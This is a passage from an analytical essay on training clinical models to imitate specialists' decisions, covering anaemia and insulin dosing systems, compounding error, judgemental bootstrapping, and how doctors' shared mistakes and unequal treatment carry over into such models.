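Concordance also gives every decision equal weight. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), which deals with patients at risk of shock, points out that most recorded decisions occur in stable, routine states where any reasonable action leads to much the same result. Only a minority are pivotal. A model could match specialists on all the routine decisions but fail on the few for which a junior doctor needs a specialist.

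Because a physician's choice is not always the only good one, Ohara and colleagues reviewed each disagreement between AISACS and the physician. Counting the advice they judged acceptable raised the score to between 92 and 98 per cent across ESAs and iron. These figures are less trustworthy than the plain concordance figures, because the reviewers did not look for cases in which AISACS and the physician agreed on a poor decision. The review could therefore raise the score but not lower it.

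The credit for early advice is also hard to interpret. AISACS may sometimes have detected the need for a change before the physicians did, which would be valuable. But a program that advises many changes will sometimes, by chance, advise one shortly before a physician makes it. Late recording could also make advice look early in the two sets of test records, because the developers had redated only the training data. Late recording can't fully explain the early advice, though, since it was just as common among the redated decisions.

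The smaller hospital had the lowest plain concordance. It also had the most advice that reviewers accepted even though it differed from the physicians' for reasons other than timing. Ohara and colleagues take this as a sign of flexibility. It could equally mean that two or three directions are often defensible, in which case neither agreement nor disagreement is good evidence of skill or the lack of it. In a fairer review, doctors would see both directions for each patient, without knowing which came from AISACS, and choose the one they preferred.

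A model that agreed perfectly with the physicians would do only as well as they did. They kept haemoglobin in the target range about 74 per cent of the time in the training data and 73 per cent in the hospital's test records. That is respectable, since *Usage of the Anemia Control Model* cites findings that only 45 to 65 per cent of dialysis patients consistently stay in range, but it leaves room for improvement. In a small randomised trial, *Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability*, doses from a mathematical model of red cell production kept patients in range more often than standard care did.

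A test of AISACS should measure patients' haemoglobin. Lim, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for four outcome-trained models in *Computer-assisted prescription of erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in patients undergoing maintenance hemodialysis*, randomly assigning 124 patients to doses from a model or from a doctor. Haemoglobin was in range for 69.7 per cent of patients in the model group and 73.5 per cent in the doctor group, and only the simplest of the four models met the trial's standard for being no worse than the doctors. Concordance figures could not have shown this result. Ohara and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether AISACS gives better directions than physicians, and they call for a prospective study at several hospitals.

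### When the record does not contain the right answer

The AISACS data at least included what the physicians ordered. For their model of children on heart-lung support, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues had no record of what the clinicians did. They had hourly measurements for 78 patients at a Dallas children's hospital, with an average of 215 hours per child, and had to infer the clinicians' actions from changes in those measurements. If a value rose or fell by more than a threshold within an hour, they recorded an increase or a decrease. Otherwise, they recorded no change.

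This works reasonably well for the concentration of oxygen that the machine delivers, which clinicians set directly. The threshold for that setting was 10 percentage points. But the other three "actions" were changes in the child's own readings: the pressure of oxygen in the blood, the pressure of carbon dioxide, and the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Those readings can change because a clinician adjusted the machine, the child's lungs are recovering, or a blood clot is forming. A model trained on such labels therefore predicts a mix of what the clinicians will do and what the child's body will do.

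The researchers compared three kinds of model, testing each on one child at a time after training it on the other children. Most hours involved no change, so they used balanced measures and warned that plain accuracy can mislead. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables, did best on most of the actions, and its probabilities were closest to the observed frequencies. This is good evidence that TabPFN suits small medical datasets. However, nobody had recorded most of the decisions it was meant to predict, so the result is only weak evidence that it learned the clinicians' judgement.

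A record shows which treatments a patient received but not whether they were the right ones. For this reason, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* that models trained without expert review "can only learn to mimic the status quo". They studied patients who suddenly got worse on general wards at four American health systems. Rather than learn directly from the recorded treatments, they had reviewers read the charts of 2,480 such patients and list the treatments they considered lifesaving. The reviewers could see test results and responses to treatment from after the crisis began, and they could list a treatment that the patient never received.

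The resulting models imitate judgments the reviewers made with hindsight, so they do not purely imitate ward doctors. The researchers trained the models at three health systems and tested them on 622 patients at the fourth. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who needed a treatment above one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The average across models ranged from 0.87 for drugs that control heart rhythm to 0.66 for drugs that prevent clotting.

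Pulick and colleagues think the differences partly reflect what the data contained. The models had heart rate, which often shows that a patient needs a rhythm drug. The score for diuretics, which remove excess fluid, was only 0.70. A doctor considering a diuretic looks at a chest X-ray and examines the patient for signs of fluid overload, but the models had neither the X-rays nor the exam findings. Having experts correct the labels in a dataset wouldn't supply this missing information.

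### Errors that build up during treatment

The tests of AISACS and the heart-lung model have another weakness, which affects any treatment that involves a series of decisions. Each test decision starts from a state that the real clinicians' earlier decisions had produced. If juniors followed the model for six months, its own advice would shape the states it was later used on. For example, if AISACS advised two unnecessary increases in a row, the patient's haemoglobin might reach a level that the senior physicians rarely allowed, and the model would have few examples of what to do next.

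Machine-learning researchers call this problem compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how small mistakes move a robot into situations that are unlikely in the expert's demonstrations, where it makes further mistakes. Suppose a model departs from the specialist in 2 per cent of decisions while the patient is in a familiar state, but gets every decision wrong after its first mistake. It would make an average of about 1.0 wrong decisions in a course of ten decisions, and about 3.7 in a course of twenty. If mistakes did not affect later decisions, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

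In the worst case, the harm grows roughly with the square of the number of decisions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this older result is often too pessimistic. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the model uses one rule throughout, fitting the model by maximum likelihood can keep the harm proportional to the number of decisions. Doctors are less consistent, and when experts vary their choices, the harm can again grow with the square of that number unless a wrong action is fairly easy to recover from.

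A model that picks from a short list of actions, such as UP, STAY and DOWN, is also much less prone to errors that build up from step to step than one that sets an exact dose. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions can take any value in a range, a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps for some systems, even though those systems settle down on their own after small disturbances.

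These proofs concern worst cases, so they don't show that a model for insulin doses will go badly wrong. Foster and colleagues found no such growth in error in experiments with a simulated walking robot, whose movements are also continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary imitation works much better if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. AISACS may benefit from this because its demonstrators' patients had haemoglobin out of range about a quarter of the time, so the training data should include many examples of physicians bringing it back. A junior doctor can also stop the error from growing by rejecting an odd suggestion, provided they recognise it as odd.

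A more reliable remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in which developers run the model, ask an expert for the correct action in the situations it reached, add the answers to the training data and train again. A hospital could do this by having specialists review patients whom juniors had treated with the model's advice, but this would take up the time of specialists, who are already scarce.

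### Policies that doctors can read

Junior doctors could recognise bad advice more easily if they could inspect the model's policy. Decision trees are a natural choice because many guidelines already take that form. For example, if the temperature is above a certain value, check the white cell count, and if that is also raised, give an antibiotic. In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) trained trees that also carry forward a summary of the patient's history, so the same result can lead to different actions at different visits.

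The researchers asked five British clinicians to rate, out of ten, how well they could understand each model's decision process. POETREE scored 8.3, an ordinary tree that ignored the patient's history scored 9.3, and a neural network scored 0.3. The researchers also used the models to predict which of 4,222 intensive-care patients would receive antibiotics, based on eight measurements such as temperature and blood pressure. POETREE's AUROC was 0.68, about the same as the neural network's 0.67. The ordinary tree, which the clinicians had found easiest to understand, had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

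*Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2024) did much better on nearly the same data. Its neural network processes the patient's history and produces a short, readable formula for the current decision. The method reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for neural networks that people can't interpret.

The readable formulas also showed that the main influence on the policy was whether the patient had already received antibiotics. This probably explains much of the accuracy, since patients tended to stay on or off antibiotics. Predicting that treatment will continue is easy and often correct, but it doesn't help a junior doctor decide whether to start it. Without the formulas, a developer could easily have taken 0.82 as a sign that the model could identify which patients needed antibiotics.

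A readable policy shows which recorded measurements go along with which decisions, but it still doesn't explain the doctor's reasoning. In another test, Pace and colleagues modelled when doctors order brain scans for patients who may have Alzheimer's disease. Their tree showed that doctors stop ordering scans once the diagnosis is clear, which agrees with published guidelines. It is encouraging that the method recovered a real rule from behaviour alone, but a junior could have learned that rule from the guideline. If a specialist's decision depends on a factor outside the record, the tree will either miss that factor or attribute the decision to a recorded measurement that happens to correlate with it.

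### What the records leave out

Much of what clinicians notice or weigh but do not record comes from the bedside. A doctor may see swollen ankles and leave them out of a hurried note. Even if the doctor does write them down, a model that uses only tables of numbers won't receive them. Lim and colleagues give examples from anaemia care, where clinics do not usually collect data on a patient's nutrition, inflammation or possible blood loss, all of which can change the response to an ESA.

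Patients' wishes are often missing too. A patient may refuse a second daily injection because it would mean giving up their job, so the doctor prescribes a weaker treatment that the patient will accept. The record may show only the prescription. A model trained on such records would recommend the weaker treatment to other patients with similar test results who would have accepted the stronger one.

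Prescriptions also show little about the options a doctor rejected. An AISACS demonstrator who gave the direction STAY may have considered an increase for ten minutes or may have glanced at a normal result and moved on, but both count as the same action. The lost detail may matter more for teaching than the decision itself, since junior doctors often learn most from hearing why a tempting option was wrong.

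Some recorded treatments reflect drug shortages or hospital rules more than doctors' judgment. If the pharmacy runs out of one antibiotic for a month, the records for that month show doctors prescribing another. The AISACS developers knew that doctors stopped iron after six weeks because of a rule, so they did not treat stopping as a decision for the model to learn. A developer who didn't know about the rule might have concluded that experienced physicians had a medical reason to stop iron then.

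Tables of orders don't include doctors' reasons for their decisions. Free-text notes include some of them, which is why it may help to train language models on notes as well as numbers. But doctors also write notes to inform colleagues and to protect themselves legally, and a busy doctor may write "continue current treatment" after careful thought without recording the reasons. A developer could ask specialists to add a sentence of explanation whenever they depart from the usual treatment. This would produce better training data than old records do, but it would give the specialists more work.

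Unrecorded information limits how closely any model can match a specialist, but a junior at the bedside can sometimes compensate by noticing signs the records omit, such as swollen ankles. The model's advice suits the average patient with the same recorded results. The junior can adjust it for what the model lacks, but knowing how much to adjust is a large part of the judgement that comes with experience.

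### Models that pick up the doctor's suspicion

Records can also mislead by containing too much of the doctor's thinking. A test order is a sign of what the doctor suspects before the result comes back. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) note that patients with a normal white cell count from a test in the middle of the night have lower three-year survival, on average, than patients with an abnormal count. The doctor who ordered the test at that hour was probably worried about something, and the worry predicts survival better than the result does.

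To test how well a model can predict from such signals, the researchers trained one almost entirely on what clinicians did. They used billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The data listed the tests, drugs and procedures from the first day, along with basic facts such as age and type of admission, but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers compared the model's AUROC with published results from models that used full medical records.

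| Outcome | Mainly clinicians' actions | Full medical record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long hospital stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is rough, because the two sets of models used different patients, and the billing data often covered much less than 24 hours. These models also predicted outcomes, not treatments. Still, the small gaps suggest that a model with the full record may get much of its accuracy from clinicians' actions, which Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe as looking over the clinician's shoulder.

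An imitation model can do the same thing, perhaps more easily, because the doctor who orders the tests often chooses the treatment as well. For example, an experienced doctor suspects that a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. The doctor orders troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle, and soon afterwards prescribes a drug to prevent clotting. A model trained on many such records may learn that a troponin order is usually followed by the drug. It will look accurate when tested on other records from experienced doctors.

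Suppose a junior sees a similar patient, takes the pain for indigestion and does not order troponin. In the training data, the absence of an order usually meant that an experienced doctor had considered the heart and was not worried. The model will therefore give the clotting drug a low probability, and the junior will think a specialist agrees that the heart is fine. The model fails because it relies on the doctor having considered the heart, which the junior has not done. Conversely, a nervous junior who orders troponin for everyone may get advice to treat patients whom a specialist would have sent home.

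AISACS largely avoids this problem because dialysis patients have their blood tested on a schedule, whether or not anyone is worried. Premise 2 is most plausible in settings like this, where routine measurements cover most of what the specialist uses. It is much less plausible for a patient newly arrived in an emergency department, where deciding what to test is a large part of the doctor's skill.

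A developer can check for the problem by testing the model on the record as it stood before any doctor had acted. Pulick and colleagues ran a similar test. They had kept treatments out of the models' inputs, but the blood-thinning drug heparin changes the result of a clotting test that the models did receive, so a model could detect that a doctor had already started treatment. When they looked only at patients who had not received a clotting drug in the previous 48 hours, the average AUROC for those drugs fell from 0.66 to 0.59. These patients may also have been harder to assess, as Pulick and colleagues point out, but they are the ones for whom a junior doctor would still have a decision to make.

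## What a model of an expert keeps and what it loses

A statistical model trained only on an expert's decisions can make better decisions than the expert, as psychologists demonstrated more than fifty years ago. This is possible because experts are inconsistent. A tired endocrinologist may order 14 units of insulin for a patient who would have received 11 units the day before. A model fitted to hundreds of the endocrinologist's insulin orders keeps the doctor's usual practice and loses most of the day-to-day variation.

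Whether the favourable half of premise 3 holds in medicine depends on why the expert's decisions vary. The model improves on the expert by ignoring the 14 units if they were a lapse, but it loses useful information if the endocrinologist chose that dose after watching the patient eat a large meal.

### Models of judges

The classic demonstration is Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Goldberg took the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, some still in training, who had each used 861 patients' scores on a personality questionnaire to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted their judgements from a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores. The psychologists' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The formulas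 averaged 0.31. The gain was small, but each formula's weights came entirely from the judgements of the psychologist it was compared with.

Psychologists call this method judgemental bootstrapping, because the judges seem to pull themselves up by their own bootstraps. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan collected several such comparisons in *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974) and added cruder formulas. One kind used random weights, but each item had to count in the right direction, so a better exam result always raised a student's predicted grades. Another kind gave every item the same weight. The table shows two of their tasks.

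| Source of the prediction | Psychosis or neurosis: correlation with the truth | Graduate students' grades: correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, on average | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Models of the judges, on average | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Random weights in the right direction, on average | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Weights fitted to the true results | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The models of the judges beat the judges in both tasks, but models with random weights did about as well. The judges' sense of how much each item mattered added almost nothing, and the improvement came from applying a sensible rule the same way every time. Anyone hoping to pass on specialists' judgement therefore can't assume that an imitation model has captured their experience just because it performs as well as they do, since a crude textbook rule might have done as well too.

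The economist Colin Camerer worked out when bootstrapping should succeed in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981). The analysis rests on an equation that psychologists use to break down a judge's accuracy:

judge's accuracy = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G · Rₑ

Accuracy is again a correlation with the truth. Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the recorded items predicts the truth, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum of the same items predicts the judge's judgments. G is the correlation between those two sums, so it is high if the judge weighs the items properly. C is the correlation between the two sums' prediction errors. It is above zero if the judge departs from the second sum for good reasons, such as a combination of symptoms that the sum misses or a fact that nobody recorded.

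The model gains accuracy by removing Rₛ, which is below 1 for any judge whom the formula can't predict perfectly, but it loses the second term. If G is 0.8, Rₑ is 0.7, Rₛ is 0.8 and C is 0.1, the judge's accuracy is about 0.49 and the model's is 0.56. With the other values unchanged, the judge is more accurate than the model only if C is above about 0.26. Camerer concluded that C is usually too small for this, so bootstrapping should improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions.

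Later evidence mostly supports this. In their meta-analysis *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Esther Kaufmann and Werner Wittmann (2016) found that models of judges were, overall, more accurate than the judges themselves. They found no clear sign that the advantage depended on the field, medicine included, or on whether the judges were experts or novices.

However, Goldberg's psychologists saw only the 11 scores that the formula also received, and much of this research uses similar paper exercises. The judges did not see the patients, so unrecorded information could not raise C. A doctor on a ward can see whether the patient is eating. Camerer's conclusion is therefore safest for decisions that doctors make mostly from a chart, and insulin dosing fits this description better than most bedside medicine does.

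### The errors in one insulin dose

Correlations also hide errors that are the same for every patient. If a doctor always ordered exactly five units too many, the doses ordered would still correlate perfectly with the ideal doses. Measuring errors in units and squaring them is more useful for a drug like insulin, because the squares of independent errors can be added.

Suppose specialists' doses go wrong in three ways. All specialists share a tendency to order 0.5 units too much, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook. Each also has a personal tendency to order too much or too little, which varies between specialists with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1 unit. Each specialist's doses for similar patients also vary from day to day for no good reason, with a standard deviation of 2 units. The average squared error for one specialist is then 0.5² +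 1² + 2², or 5.25, and the typical error is the square root of that, about 2.29 units.

With enough cases, a model of that specialist averages away the day-to-day noise and keeps both biases. A model of ten specialists also averages their personal biases, which divides that squared error by ten. If b is the shared bias, s the spread of personal biases, k the number of specialists and u the spread of whatever the record leaves out, then

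model's squared error = b² + s²/k + u²

So far u has been zero. Now suppose that the ideal dose also depends on things that nobody records and that the recorded measurements can't predict, such as how much of their dinner the patient will eat. These shift the ideal dose with a standard deviation of 3 units, and the specialist judges them perfectly. The specialist's error stays the same, but every model's squared error grows by 9.

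| Who sets the dose | Typical error if the record holds everything relevant | Typical error if unrecorded information matters |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 2.29 units | 2.29 units |
| Model of that specialist | 1.12 units | 3.20 units |
| Model of ten specialists | 0.59 units | 3.06 units |

In the first case, the model of one specialist makes half the specialist's error. In the second, it is clearly worse than the specialist, and copying ten specialists hardly helps because all ten used information that the model never receives. The model of one specialist is as accurate as the specialist when the unrecorded information has a spread of 2 units, the same as the noise.

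A developer can't tell from the records how much of the specialists' departure from the model is noise and how much is good use of unrecorded information, because both appear as doses that the model fails to predict. One way to separate them is to have two specialists examine the same patients and choose doses independently. If both depart from the model in the same direction, they are probably responding to something real about the patient, though they may also share a bias. If they disagree, at least one of them is adding error.

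The records can limit estimates of how much unrecorded information affected the doctors' doses, though. The doses predicted by the model of Chen and colleagues typically differed from those in their test data by only 1.3 units. That gap includes the doctors' noise, their use of unrecorded information and the model's own mistakes. Averaged over those patients, the doctors' use of unrecorded information can therefore hardly have moved doses by more than about 1.3 units, which is much less than in the example. This makes insulin a favourable case for imitation. But an average can hide a few patients whose doses the doctor changed by ten units after noticing something important, and it can't show information that the doctors should have used but ignored.

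The calculation also assumes that the training records include many similar patients. If they include only four, a quarter of the squared noise remains, and the first model's error rises from 1.12 to 1.50 units. The model's advice will therefore be noisier for unusual patients.

A model that is worse than the specialist it learned from can still be better than a junior doctor. Suppose a junior has the same biases and noise as the specialist but hasn't yet learned to judge how much patients will eat. The junior's typical error is then about 3.77 units, compared with 3.20 for the model. Premise 3 requires only that the model be better than the junior. But a junior who has learned to use some of the unrecorded information would have to give that up to follow the model closely.

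### Learning from many doctors

Recent work extends the old result to generative models, which learn to produce text, moves or decisions like those in their training data. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models to imitate chess players and asked when a model could play better than every player it had learned from. A model trained only on games by players rated 1,000 or below reached a rating of around 1,500.

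The model improved when it nearly always chose the most probable move. This works like a majority vote, because weak players make different mistakes and a bad move rarely gets the most votes. When the model instead picked moves at random according to the probabilities it had learned, it reproduced the players' mistakes as often as they made them. The theory shows that such a model can't beat the best player it learned from.

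Treatment software that displays only the most likely option can be more or less accurate than the specialists it learned from. If specialists choose the right direction for a dose in 60 per cent of similar cases and each of the two wrong directions in 20 per cent, the software will be right every time. If they choose one wrong direction in 50 per cent of cases and the right one in 40 per cent, the software will be wrong every time, which is worse than any of the specialists.

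The chess result also depended on variety in the players' mistakes. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not play better than they did, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller range of mistakes in its training data. Specialists who trained together at one hospital may likewise make similar mistakes. Chess also has no unrecorded information, because the list of moves fully determines the position. For medicine, the chess result therefore supports only the favourable case in the table.

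Averaging can also combine two sound plans into an unsafe one. For a patient whose glucose is running low, one specialist might stop a glucose-lowering tablet and keep insulin at 18 units, while another might keep the tablet and cut insulin to 10. A model that predicts the tablet and the insulin dose separately could recommend the tablet with 14 units, which neither specialist would have chosen and which could push the patient's glucose too low. Developers can avoid this by having the model predict the whole plan together, but this requires more data.

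### Copying everyone or only the best

If averaging is useful, copying every doctor in a hospital might work better than copying a few good ones. Researchers at Stanford tested this in 2018 on hospital orders, which are the tests, drugs and procedures that doctors request for inpatients. Using records from 2010 to 2013, they compared the 30-day death rate among each of 1,822 clinicians' patients with the rate expected for those patients. They identified 397 low-mortality clinicians and 110 high-mortality ones. They then trained one program on the low-mortality clinicians' patients and another on all the clinicians' patients to list suitable orders for a new patient.

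The researchers compared the lists with clinical guidelines for six common reasons for admission. Across the six, the program that learned from all clinicians had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a recommended order above one that guidelines don't recommend) of 0.86 to 0.91. The program that learned from low-mortality clinicians scored 0.79 to 0.84. Order sets, the checklists that hospital committees write by hand, scored 0.65 to 0.77.

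The result suggests that developers needn't search hard for the best doctors, but the comparison was uneven, because the researchers trained the first program on 5,230 patients and the second on 1,046. Five times as many patients would help any program learn which orders go with which illness, whoever the doctors were. In the dosing formula, the personal biases of a few hundred doctors already average out almost completely, so adding more doctors should help little. The extra patients are therefore a more likely explanation than the extra doctors. Training both programs on 1,046 patients would have tested this.

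Guidelines are also the wrong standard for judging the proposal. Experiential judgement is by definition what guidelines leave out, so a program could match the guidelines perfectly without having any of it. If the low-mortality clinicians knew when to depart from the guideline, a program that had learned this from them would have scored lower for it.

The researchers partly addressed this by also comparing the lists with the orders doctors had placed for patients who did better than expected. The program trained on everyone again scored highest, with an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for the low-mortality program and 0.78 for order sets. This standard is closer to what matters, but many of those patients will have done well by luck or because of something other than their orders. The low-mortality group also probably included many ordinary doctors whose results were good by luck.

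A companion study, *Inpatient Clinical Order Patterns Machine-Learned From Teaching Versus Attending-Only Medical Services* (2018), compared which orders tended to occur together in a university service staffed by teams of senior doctors and trainees and in one staffed only by fully qualified doctors. There were some differences, but the top results were similar and matched guidelines in both. This suggests that the trainees' orders did not make the records much worse to learn from.

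This is reassuring about routine care but unsurprising, because senior doctors supervise the trainees' orders. It is less useful to a junior doctor who needs help, because every doctor knows the most common orders for pneumonia and specialists show their experience in the less common ones.

*ClinicNet*, also from Stanford, illustrates how imperfectly such programs predict what a doctor will do. Within the next day, clinicians placed about 32 per cent of the orders it predicted, compared with 15 per cent for order sets. Each method identified a little under half of the orders that clinicians placed. Its developers warned that the approach may not suit areas where past ordering was wrong, and argued for also keeping the manually written order sets.

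*OrderRex*, an Atlas of Science account of another such recommender, describes the same worry as a choice between "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". It also defends such recommenders by arguing that the alternative is a doctor relying on individual experience. That is the right comparison, but making it requires evidence about patients.

### From paper tests to patients

Several studies from the Shanghai group that developed the insulin systems come closer to providing it. Wang and colleagues had 15 doctors choose doses for 40 past patients, 226 doses in all, and compared the doses from the doctors and from their hybrid system with those of an expert panel. Junior doctors, with one to three years of experience, differed from the panel by an average of 1.46 units. Doctors with four to seven years differed by 1.27 units, the system by 1.18 and senior doctors by 0.95.

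The system therefore ranked between the seniors and everyone else, as the proposal requires. The seniors' lead over the juniors also supports premise 1, at least for insulin. But the panel's doses were the standard, so part of the seniors' lead may reflect habits they share with the panel. Because the system is a hybrid, its success also can't be credited to imitation alone.

Chen and colleagues tried their system on 23 inpatients for about a week. Doctors accepted 97.8 per cent of its doses, and average glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L between the first and last days. The trial had no comparison group, so the fall is weak evidence that the system works, because patients whose diabetes is out of control usually improve in hospital, where they eat regular meals and someone adjusts their insulin every day.

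Chen and colleagues give the same registration number for their trial as Fudan University's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Insulin Titration System (iNCDSS)*, which is registered as a randomised trial comparing the system with doctors in 44 patients. If the 23 patients were one arm of that trial, the other arm's results would be much more informative than the fall in glucose.

### The 2025 insulin trial

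The best evidence that a system trained on doctors' doses can match specialists is the randomised trial by Ying and colleagues. They recruited 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes on endocrinology wards at three hospitals in Shanghai. For half, the system developed by Chen and colleagues proposed each day's insulin doses, which doctors reviewed on their morning round. For the other half, three endocrinologists with more than ten years of experience chose the doses. All patients wore glucose sensors for five days, but the doctors did not use the readings to make decisions.

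Patients in the system group spent an average of 76.4 per cent of the time in the target glucose range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, compared with 73.6 per cent in the specialist group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points in the system's favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. No patient in either group had a glucose level below 2.2 mmol/L, the trial's threshold for severe low blood sugar.

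The trial tested for non-inferiority, which means ruling out that the new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. Ying and colleagues set the margin at 6 percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day. The worst plausible result was 2.7 points, or about 39 minutes a day, so the system passed comfortably. The trial did not show that the system was better than the specialists, because the interval includes zero. Glucose before breakfast was lower in the system group, at 7.3 against 7.9 mmol/L, but this was one of many secondary comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

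Insulin acts within hours, so five days is long enough to see whether doses bring glucose into range. It is too short to show whether glucose stays well controlled at home or whether patients have fewer complications years later. Rare harms also remain uncertain, because even with no severe episode among 75 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 4 per cent.

Specialists also gave the system a lot of help. Endocrinologists chose each patient's type of insulin regimen before the trial began, so the system only adjusted doses within that regimen. Doctors could also reject its proposals. They accepted 752 of 760, which suggests that most looked sensible. But the eight they rejected may have been the dangerous ones, and a junior doctor working alone might have accepted them.

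The trial mostly covered patients who are relatively easy to dose. Ying and colleagues excluded people with severe infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and those due for surgery. They also acknowledge that the trial did not cover patients on steroids or patients whose glucose was raised by acute illness. The system therefore remains untested on patients for whom a specialist's experience seems most valuable, such as one whose steroid dose was halved that morning.

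How well the trial tests imitation also depends on which records the system learned from. Chen and colleagues call them "high quality" electronic notes. If that means complete notes, the system learned from whatever the doctors in a specialist department ordered, good or bad, and the trial is a fair test of copying them. If it means notes from patients whose glucose responded well, the developers had already used outcomes to select the better decisions, and the trial tests imitation and selection together. A hospital that wants to repeat the result with its own records would need to know which kind of notes the system learned from.

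The result also does not show that the system captured anything that textbooks lack. Dawes and Corrigan's random weights did about as well as models of real judges, and a simple written rule for raising and lowering insulin might have done as well as this system. A third group of patients, dosed by such a rule, would have shown whether it did. If the system had done better than the rule, that would have shown that the specialists' records contributed something beyond consistency.

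Few other trials address this question. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven. Five concerned type 1 diabetes, and several tested automatic insulin pumps or dose calculators for patients. The reviewers judged the seven too different to combine. They regard the trial by Ying and colleagues as robust evidence that such a system can match expert endocrinologists, and count its comparison with experienced doctors as a strength. That comparison is a strength for testing premise 3, but the proposal is for junior doctors to use the advice, and the trial had no group of juniors working with or without it.

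### The dialysis trial

The trial of anaemia dosing by Lim and colleagues was better blinded than the insulin trial, in which the treating doctors knew which patients were receiving the system's doses. The anaemia trial's registry entry, Kaohsiung Medical University Chung-Ho Memorial Hospital's *A Model of Computer-assisted Prescription of Erythropoiesis-stimulating Agents (ESA)*, describes it as double-blind, with a haemoglobin target of 11 grams per decilitre for both doctors and models.

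The three models that failed the trial's non-inferiority test (margin 0.25 grams per decilitre) may still be as good as doctors, because a small trial can fail to rule out a difference even when none exists. The one success is weak evidence about copying experts, because all four models were outcome-trained, so the skill of the doctors whose records supplied the data mattered less than it would for an imitation model. For Ohara and colleagues, whose AISACS does copy experienced physicians, the trial is mainly useful as a design to follow. They could randomly assign patients to doses from AISACS, from the physicians it copied or from a simple written rule.

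## How systematic errors and unequal treatment are copied

Averaging over many cases does not remove a mistake that most experienced doctors make in the same direction. Premise 3 therefore depends on how many such mistakes there are and how serious they are, and some are serious. Concordance can't reveal them, because it measures how often the model agrees with the doctors who made them.

### Why a shared mistake counts as a correct answer

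*Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar, 2020) describes behaviour cloning as ordinary classification. The training data include no reward (a score for how well things turned out). In maximum likelihood training, the loss for each decision is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the doctor's choice. The loss is small whenever p is high, whether or not the treatment was good.

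Suppose 1,000 hospital patients have equally painful fractures and would all benefit from a strong painkiller. Doctors prescribe it to 80 per cent of the 800 patients in group A but only 45 per cent of the 200 in group B. The model that best fits these records predicts a prescription with probability 0.80 for group A and 0.45 for group B. A fairer model that predicted 0.80 for both groups would have an average loss of 0.99 in group B instead of 0.69, so training would lower its group B prediction towards 0.45.

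Software that displays only the most likely treatment makes the inequality worse.

| | Group A patients for whom the painkiller is chosen | Group B patients for whom the painkiller is chosen | Agreement with the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 80% | 45% | |
| Software showing the most likely treatment | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Software that always advises the painkiller | 100% | 100% | 73% |

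Following the majority vote corrects the doctors' lapses in group A. In group B, where the doctors fall short for some patients, following it means falling short for all of them. The software that gives the best advice has the lower concordance. Ten times as many records would only make the estimate of 0.45 more precise.

Reporting concordance separately for each group might help, since agreement is only 55 per cent in group B compared with 80 per cent in group A, but it can miss mistakes that doctors make consistently. If the doctors had given the painkiller to only 10 per cent of group B, the software would have agreed with them 90 per cent of the time, and its performance would have looked better because their mistake was more consistent.

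In this example, a developer could solve the problem by deleting the patient's group from the data, provided no other items reveal it. Doctors prescribed the painkiller for 73 per cent of all 1,000 patients, so without the group, the software would advise it for everyone. However, *Bias in vital signs?* reports that models can predict patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, and a patient's address or preferred language would often be an easier clue.

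### Mistakes that doctors share

Outdated practice is the simplest kind of shared mistake. A model trained on the prescriptions of doctors who still gave lidocaine after heart attacks would have recommended it too. Records also lag behind practice, so even if every doctor stopped using a drug tomorrow, a model trained on the last five years of prescriptions would keep recommending it until its developers retrained it.

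Doctors also delay stepping up treatment that isn't working, which researchers call clinical inertia. In a 2013 study of the records of more than 80,000 British patients with type 2 diabetes, Kamlesh Khunti and colleagues found that patients whose long-term blood sugar was well above target on one glucose-lowering drug typically waited more than a year and a half for a second. Some of these patients will have refused another drug or promised to change their diet, but probably not most. An imitation model trained on such records would learn that the usual response to high blood sugar is to leave treatment unchanged.

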